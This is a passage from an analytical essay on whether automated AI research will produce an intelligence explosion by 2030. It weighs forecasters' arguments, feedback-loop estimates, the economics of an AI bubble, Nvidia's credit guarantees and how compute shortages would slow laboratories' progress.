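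Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. Five weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate weakens this part of his case, though he could reply that a doubling falls far short of a runaway process.

Several of his arguments concern the resources needed just to maintain the current pace of progress. Progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so a steady pace takes exponentially more resources, and laboratories may need better AI merely to maintain it. If a laboratory had to triple its research effort every year to keep improving at the same rate, and it began with 1,000 researchers and relied on hiring, it would need 243,000 after five years. AI could do a great deal of work by filling that gap without making progress any faster, so not every task it takes over should be counted as an acceleration.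 METR's estimate suggests, however, that AI has recently done more than fill the gap.

Finally, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He illustrates this with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who arrive at a much smaller gap. They multiply three numbers:

strength of the loop = *r* × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from efficiency

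The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1. The estimate uses 1 for *r* and 6.5 for the last number, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on engineers' reports, the estimated gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That makes the strength of the loop about 0.6, so it would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

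The paper also describes another way to estimate the gain in research effort, which can produce a gap as large as Naam's. By this method, a point on the index is worth running roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AIs, for which no data exist. If the share were a tenth, a point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak. If the share rose to half, the 30% figure would put the loop almost at the threshold.

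Both methods measure the loop while people still do much of the research, but Patel is predicting what happens after AI takes that work over. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam's calculation is therefore a good argument that an explosion had not begun by September, but a weaker one that it won't begin in 2028. Naam writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

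Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog *Noahpinion* after a long private debate with Naam, is agnostic. He doubts the question matters much in practice because he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, with or without an explosion.

Nathan Lambert had reached a similar conclusion six months before Naam. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argued that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff. He wrote in March that another big step for language models was hard to imagine and that it was unclear what they would master that year outside coding and operating a computer through text commands. AI's mathematical results came within months. They are a reason to discount that part of his argument, but they don't show that research compounds.

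### Odds offered after the essay

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the clearest later answer on whether faster research would compound. In the discussion he published on 27 November, Patel asked Erdil why he thought extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon. Erdil gave only a 10–20% chance to a "software-only singularity" in the next three years. By this he meant that AIs with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data keep finding better ways to use them, until perhaps ten years of progress happens in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies higher odds.

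Erdil's example is progress at 20 times the normal rate, while Patel's is about six times. Someone could share Erdil's doubts about a 20-fold speedup and still give Patel's year of compressed progress better odds than 10–20%.

Daniel Kokotajlo puts the same possibility at over 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot afterwards. Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. Limiting chips alone would not be enough if software could keep accelerating on the chips that laboratories already have.

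### Jim's job

Jim, the commenter who uses AI daily at work, wrote under Patel's essay that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Many employers would say the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

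Patel largely agrees with Jim about current models. He uses AI every day, he says, but thinks models still do worse than people at most work. He considers them good at well-scoped coding, but says this is a small part of IT, which he estimates is 1% of the economy. Jim shouldn't expect to see an explosion from his position.

Patel replies that narrow AI can still set off general progress if it is good at AI research. He says GPT-6 is also narrow, but far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He expects automated research to repeat that improvement within a year of a system "like GPT-7 or GPT-8".

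Jim's experience in November 2026 is about what one would expect if Patel is right, so it is weak evidence against the forecast. The evidence would be stronger if Jim still noticed no improvement a year or two after AIs had matched the best AI researchers.

The reply assumes that the skills AI uses to improve AI will keep improving its other skills. Cunningham and colleagues model a case where this assumption fails. Better algorithms improve a narrow ability to do AI research, which leads to still better algorithms, but this loop doesn't improve the broad abilities that matter in the economy. Research could then accelerate while ordinary work does not. They suggest this could happen if existing methods are enough to beat people at optimising algorithms but a shortage of data limits AI in other practical fields.

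By Patel's own account, six years of progress took AI from GPT-3 to a system that still can't edit his videos. His comparison with GPT-3 therefore depends on the assumption that another improvement of that size would bring the skills the last one didn't. It might, if automated researchers worked out how models can learn on the job as people do. But if they mostly found cheaper ways to train the same kind of model, another six years' worth of progress could produce a system that is even better at mathematics but still can't edit his videos.

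The way developers have taught models economic skills gives some reason for doubt. The companies that sell practice environments, an industry invertedpassion puts at $10 billion, cover the economy one small subsector at a time. invertedpassion expects the resulting superintelligence to be "jagged", very strong at some things and weak at others. Jagged AI would fall short of Patel's definition of superintelligence.

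Kokotajlo expects such gaps to close quickly. He thinks current models' need for huge amounts of data will "melt away" once progress accelerates, and that AIs will then learn quickly from all sorts of experience. An AI that could pick up a trade from a few weeks of watching and practising would not need an industry to build exercises for it. Much of the disagreement about effects on ordinary work is over whether automated researchers can develop AIs that learn this way using the tests available to them, which was also Cindy Wu's worry.

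### From capable models to changed workplaces

Patel's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, but employers can take a long time to use the AI that already exists. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post from May 2026, separates faster improvement of models from the effects on society, which depend on deployment and adoption. Its author suspects that better capabilities will do less to remove obstacles to either than people often assume.

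In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss an extreme version of this question. They disagree about when AIs and robots could maintain and expand their own chip factories, mines and power plants with no human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

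Lee's pessimism comes largely from reporting on robots. Six years ago he visited a university where small robots delivered lunch along the pavements. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still haven't spread that widely. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that developers will have good commercial reasons to train AIs on such knowledge, and that sufficiently capable AIs could recover the rest by trial and error.

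However, Lee's argument has little bearing on Patel's definition of superintelligence. He accepts that AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions, with people wearing earpieces carrying out its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. Superintelligence could therefore arrive by 2030, as Patel expects, while much of the physical economy still depends on human labour.

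Slow adoption could still hold back the research. Laboratories pay for their chips partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors who expect much more revenue later. If firms like Jim's never find that AI makes them more productive, laboratories will have a harder time paying for the chips that automated researchers would need for their experiments.

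## Whether an AI bubble would count against the forecast

Patel predicted what AI systems will be able to do, not what AI companies will earn, so he could be right even if everyone who paid for the systems lost money. If laboratories ran short of money for chips, many people would say that an AI bubble had burst, and some would add that Patel had been wrong, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

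Earnings depend on whether a technology works, but also on how many companies sell it, what they can charge and how much they spent building it. In the 1840s British investors put enormous sums into railway companies. The trains ran and changed the country, but companies had built competing lines, traffic brought in less than promoters had promised, and many shareholders lost heavily.

| | AI research is automated soon | AI research is not automated soon |
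|---|---|---|
| **AI assets are overpriced** | Like the railways, AI works but competition and overbuilding eat the profits | Like the expert systems of the 1980s, AI disappoints its buyers and the market for its special hardware collapses |
| **AI assets are not overpriced** | Like the smartphone, AI does what its makers hoped and early shareholders get rich | Like cloud computing, AI is a profitable business that doesn't transform research |

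AI investors could lose money, as railway investors did, if competitors cheaply copied every advance. In a June article in Fortune (2026), the head of a research team called Digital Planet argued that companies buying AI were struggling to find a return on it and that cheaper open-source models did just as well. A laboratory might automate its research completely and still earn little, because customers could soon get something similar for much less.

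Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, expects AI to disappoint both its investors and its users. In June he said that neither SpaceX nor Anthropic was worth even $1 trillion, NDTV reported. In July he argued that AI got off to a "bad start" by beginning with language, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has AI valuation concerns*. If AIs matched the best AI researchers in 2028, that would refute his technical argument, but he could still be right about the valuations.

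The blogger Noah Smith, by contrast, takes the possibility of a bust seriously, although he expects strongly superhuman AI soon. His October post "AI vs. the railroads" led to a podcast with Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*. The podcast, *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom* (Smith and Azhar, 2026), came out on 9 November, four days before Patel's essay. They discussed the possibility of an AI bust, but Smith didn't think they had reached any firm conclusions.

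### Thompson's reasons for saying no

On 17 November, while Nvidia's shares were still falling, Thompson wrote "No!" in answer to whether the bubble had popped, though he was not replying to Patel. He cited the economist Jason Furman, who calculated that the share prices of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had risen about 135% since the end of 2019, while their earnings had risen about 125%. Investors were therefore paying only about 4% more for each dollar of earnings than at the end of 2019. Nvidia was trading at less than 13 times its earnings, whereas several popular stocks in the dot-com bubble had traded at hundreds of times theirs.

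The low ratio is reassuring only if Nvidia's earnings last. If they halved, the same share price would be 26 times earnings. Some of Nvidia's customers can afford its chips only because Nvidia supports their borrowing, so a credit squeeze could reduce Nvidia's earnings as well as its share price.

Thompson has better evidence in the demand for chips. In the early 2000s, more than 95% of the fibre-optic cable that telecommunications companies had laid was unused. The internet succeeded anyway, but too late for many of the investors who had paid for the cable. In 2026, AI companies wanted more chips than they could get. The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, had risen by more than 50% since December 2025.

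The rental price is also relevant to one of Burry's older complaints. In November 2025 he accused the big technology companies of inflating their earnings by understating depreciation, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, recording $10 billion a year. If the chips are worthless after three years, it should have recorded $20 billion a year, and it overstated its profits by $10 billion a year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, answered that the chips last a long time and stay efficient because of Nvidia's CUDA software, according to Fortune (2025).

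A four-year-old chip design costs more to rent than it did a year ago, so it has not become worthless, which supports Kress's view. But some of the companies renting chips are spending their investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, rents could fall quickly.

Thompson also quotes Paul Kedrosky, his preferred source for predictions about the bubble, who thought Huang's departure would change Nvidia's prospects less than people supposed. Chips take so long to design and test that Nvidia already had years of products in development. Thompson still didn't think it was hard to argue that there was a bubble, given rising borrowing costs and the industry's other problems.

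### Revenue and spending

Anthropic's prospectus contains some of the best recent evidence on whether a laboratory can pay for its chips. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, went through it with the investor Evangelos Simoudis at the end of October. Anthropic's revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power had risen from 40 cents to $2.08 by the first half of 2026. The company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

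These figures make it hard to argue that nobody will pay for AI. They are less useful for predicting whether Anthropic can keep its prices up. Simoudis thought open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had not yet affected the business as he expected. He also warned that Anthropic had pushed some of its costs into debt, which could hurt if interest rates kept rising.

The industry as a whole has to earn far more than Anthropic does. In *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), his August podcast episode with the chip analyst, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that total capital spending on AI would exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If the equipment lasted five years on average, its owners would need $2 trillion a year to get their money back, before paying for electricity or making any profit.

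No existing software market is as big as $2 trillion, but the market for labour is much bigger. The launch announcement in *You Better Mechanize* puts wages at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, so $2 trillion is about 11% of American wages, or 3% of the world's. AI could earn that much by doing a modest share of everybody's work, but it might not if it were brilliant at mathematics and programming and little else.

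Many investors are therefore betting on ordinary workplaces like Jim's, where AI has so far made little difference. Patel's nearer-term prediction requires only that AI match the best AI researchers. That could happen in 2028 even if most employers were still waiting for a return on their AI spending and some of the companies that had borrowed to build data centres had gone bankrupt.

### What a falling share price can reveal

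Professional investors have money at stake, and some of them know a lot about AI. If they sold because they had stopped believing that AI would soon automate research, their doubts would be some evidence against Patel's forecast. But it would be hard to tell why they sold. A scandal at one company, for example, would probably lower its share price whether the forecast was right or wrong.

The rest of the industry is a better guide, because Huang's private life should matter much less to other chipmakers. By mid-November, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers 30 companies, had fallen about as far as Nvidia since October, so the scandal is unlikely to explain the whole drop. However, of the other causes Thompson lists, only slower revenue growth at the laboratories has much to do with how good AI is, and even that could happen because customers cut back over price while the products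 improve.

Rising borrowing costs might even result from the AI boom. In their August conversation, Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel discussed whether the big cloud companies would borrow so much for AI that they pushed up interest rates, drove countries with little stake in AI into bankruptcy and crashed the shares of companies outside the industry. An investor who sold chip shares because rates rose could have been reacting to the scale of AI investment without having any view on recursive self-improvement.

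A simple example shows how little a share price may depend on the forecast. Suppose an Nvidia share would be worth $400 if Patel is right and $150 if he is wrong. An investor who gives him a one in five chance would pay:

0.2 × $400 + 0.8 × $150 = $200

If the investor halves the odds to one in ten, the share is worth $175, a fall of 12.5%. An investor who gives the forecast no chance would still pay $150, or 25% less. With these invented values, a fall of nearly 40% would have to come partly from something else, such as doubts about what Nvidia would earn if AI progressed slowly.

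The example assumes that Nvidia would do well if Patel were right. Thompson questions this assumption when he asks whether AGI could hurt Nvidia. His subtitle mentions an ironic victim, presumably Nvidia, of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using a lot of computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Much of Nvidia's advantage is human expertise in designing chips and writing the software that runs on them. An AI as good as the best engineers could help a competitor design its own chips, or rewrite programs that depend on CUDA so that they run on other companies' chips.

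If an Nvidia share would be worth $100 if Patel is right and $150 if he is wrong, an investor who gives him a one in five chance would pay $140 for it. Halving those odds would raise the price to $145, so growing doubt about the forecast would push Nvidia's shares up. Nobody can tell from the share price whether investors are becoming more or less sceptical of Patel without knowing whether they think the shares would be worth more or less if he is right.

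A laboratory's share price would be a somewhat better measure, since the first laboratory to automate its own research might gain a large lead. But that price would also depend on competition, regulation and interest rates. Anyone who counts a crash as evidence against the forecast should also have counted the October record as evidence for it, but people who were already warning of a bubble in October probably did not.

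### How a crash could slow the research

A crash could make the forecast wrong even if it revealed nothing about AI. Laboratories need chips to test ideas, and many of those chips belong to companies that borrow to buy them. NPR's interview with Gary Marcus, which one station headlined *Nvidia's interim CEO inherits risky AI bets and a legal mess* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), was about Nvidia rather than Patel's forecast, but its bets matter to everyone who rents Nvidia's chips.

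On 15 November the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) described the size of those bets in *AI: The World Without the Kingmaker*. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he notes that Nvidia disclosed $530 billion of guarantees as of its second fiscal quarter, up from $184 billion the quarter before. These are promises to pay if other companies can't, and they don't appear as debts on Nvidia's balance sheet.

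Some of the guarantees help neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Nvidia sells a neocloud its chips at full price, then promises it a minimum income or guarantees the rent on its data centre. Lenders can then treat a risky young company almost like a safe one and lend to it cheaply. If Nvidia stopped making such promises, neoclouds would pay more interest and buy fewer chips, leaving laboratories with less computing power to rent.

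Kress had reportedly resisted some of the riskiest deals, including a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI that Nvidia then halved. Parekh expected existing deals to survive but thought new ones would be slower and smaller under Kress, which he called a tightening of AI credit. Huang's return eight days later presumably eased that worry, but a general crash would also tighten credit, whoever ran Nvidia.

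The formula used earlier for Anthropic, which makes progress proportional to (research effort × experimental compute)^0.5, shows roughly how large the effect would be. A laboratory with half the compute it planned for, but the same research effort, would progress at 71% of its planned pace. It would have to double its research effort to keep to that pace. The last column of the table covers the case in which AIs do all the research and run on the same scarce chips, so research effort falls along with compute.

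| Compute compared with plan | Effort needed to keep pace | Pace if effort is unchanged | Pace if effort falls equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 times | 87% | 75% |
| 50% | 2 times | 71% | 50% |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 55% | 30% |

A laboratory could end up in the bottom row without losing any chips. The world's stock of compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a laboratory that planned to match that growth but bought nothing for a year would have about 30% of the compute it expected.

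Suppose Patel's first threshold is two years away at the planned pace. With half the planned compute and unchanged effort, laboratories would reach it after 2.8 years, in September 2029. That is about as long as "a couple of years" can mean, and it would leave almost no time to reach superintelligence by 2030. If effort also halved, they would need four years, and the forecast would fail. A severe crash in 2027 could therefore delay progress past Patel's dates, but a delay of a year or two would not show that he was wrong about what automated research can do.

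The largest laboratories might lose less compute than the industry as a whole. Anthropic could pay for chips out of its cash for some time. OpenAI looks more exposed, since its Ohio data centre campus has up to $105 billion in credit support from Nvidia, according to a figure Parekh cites. Bankrupt neoclouds would have to sell or rent out their chips cheaply, and a laboratory with money could take over those chips. Even before the crisis, Dylan Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have most of the world's compute by 2028, because they earn more from compute than others do and so can outbid them.

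Governments might also intervene. The essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) appeared in August, after SpaceX's newly listed shares had fallen sharply and people had begun to ask whether the leading laboratories would ever be sustainably profitable. Patel's forecast doesn't depend on who owns a laboratory, and the researchers in a nationalised one might keep their jobs and chips even if its shareholders lost almost everything.

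### Forecasts as sales talk

Burry's most serious charge is that AI companies talk about powerful AI to sell shares. In mid-September, the heads of three leading AI companies called for slower development. 金融界's *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏？* (2026) reports that Burry called this self-serving. He said a slowdown would protect established companies from fast-growing rivals, and that talk of danger keeps investors enthusiastic before a company goes public. He added that large language models are not AGI, so no AI needed slowing down.

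If companies would warn about powerful AI whether or not they expected to build it, their warnings are poor evidence that it is coming, and no evidence against it. Burry's remark about AGI doesn't settle the question either. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but his forecast is about what AI will be able to do after a few more years of research.

The motive of exciting investors also explains some statements better than others. OpenAI had less reason to excite investors in September 2026 because its listing had slipped to 2027. Anthropic was closer to selling shares, but it acknowledged in its prospectus that its AI could threaten humanity's existence. Companies are legally required to disclose serious risks, so that passage is hard to read purely as advertising.

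According to IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026), Burry also cited John Ioannidis's essay on why most published research findings are false. If he meant that people should distrust the laboratories' research too, the warning applies to some of Patel's evidence more than the rest. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of its research Claude leads, and outsiders can't easily repeat that measurement, but anyone with the right software can check a proof in Lean. Patel wrote that laboratories were churning out mathematical results as "side quests to hype up future model releases", but that motive doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

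Burry also has a financial interest, so anyone who distrusts the laboratories because of theirs should be equally careful with him. He has profited from pessimism in the past, and in July he bet against the memory-chip maker Micron at about $1,052 a share. Around the start of October he wrote that markets should "tank hard" to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public, because he thought the two companies would destroy trillions of dollars of capital.

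Burry made his accusation two months before Patel's essay and aimed it at the laboratories. Patel had no company to take public, but he does have a stake in the industry as an investor in Mechanize. Sholto Douglas, whose argument about the transformer Patel uses in the essay, is also an investor. Signalbase reports that Mechanize builds practice environments for AI, sells them to leading laboratories, and raised $9.1 million in an early funding round. The company would benefit if the laboratories spent more on automating work, but it might suffer if automated researchers learned to build the environments themselves. It therefore isn't obvious that Patel's investment would gain if his prediction came true.

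Patel also earns money from sponsors. In an August advertisement for Grok Bot, an assistant made by the AI developer xAI, he described using it to search for a new human editor. In September he promoted Grok Bot again, along with Antithesis, which tests software and has more to test as AI agents write more code. Six days later he promoted Grok Bot again and the trading firm Jane Street, which was about to host a debate on the intelligence explosion.

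These companies may all prefer an audience excited about AI, and a bold prediction probably attracts more listeners than a cautious one. But Patel had many of the same incentives when he argued the other side. Mechanize launched in April 2025 with Patel among its listed investors, and two months later he published an essay explaining why he didn't think AGI was right around the corner.
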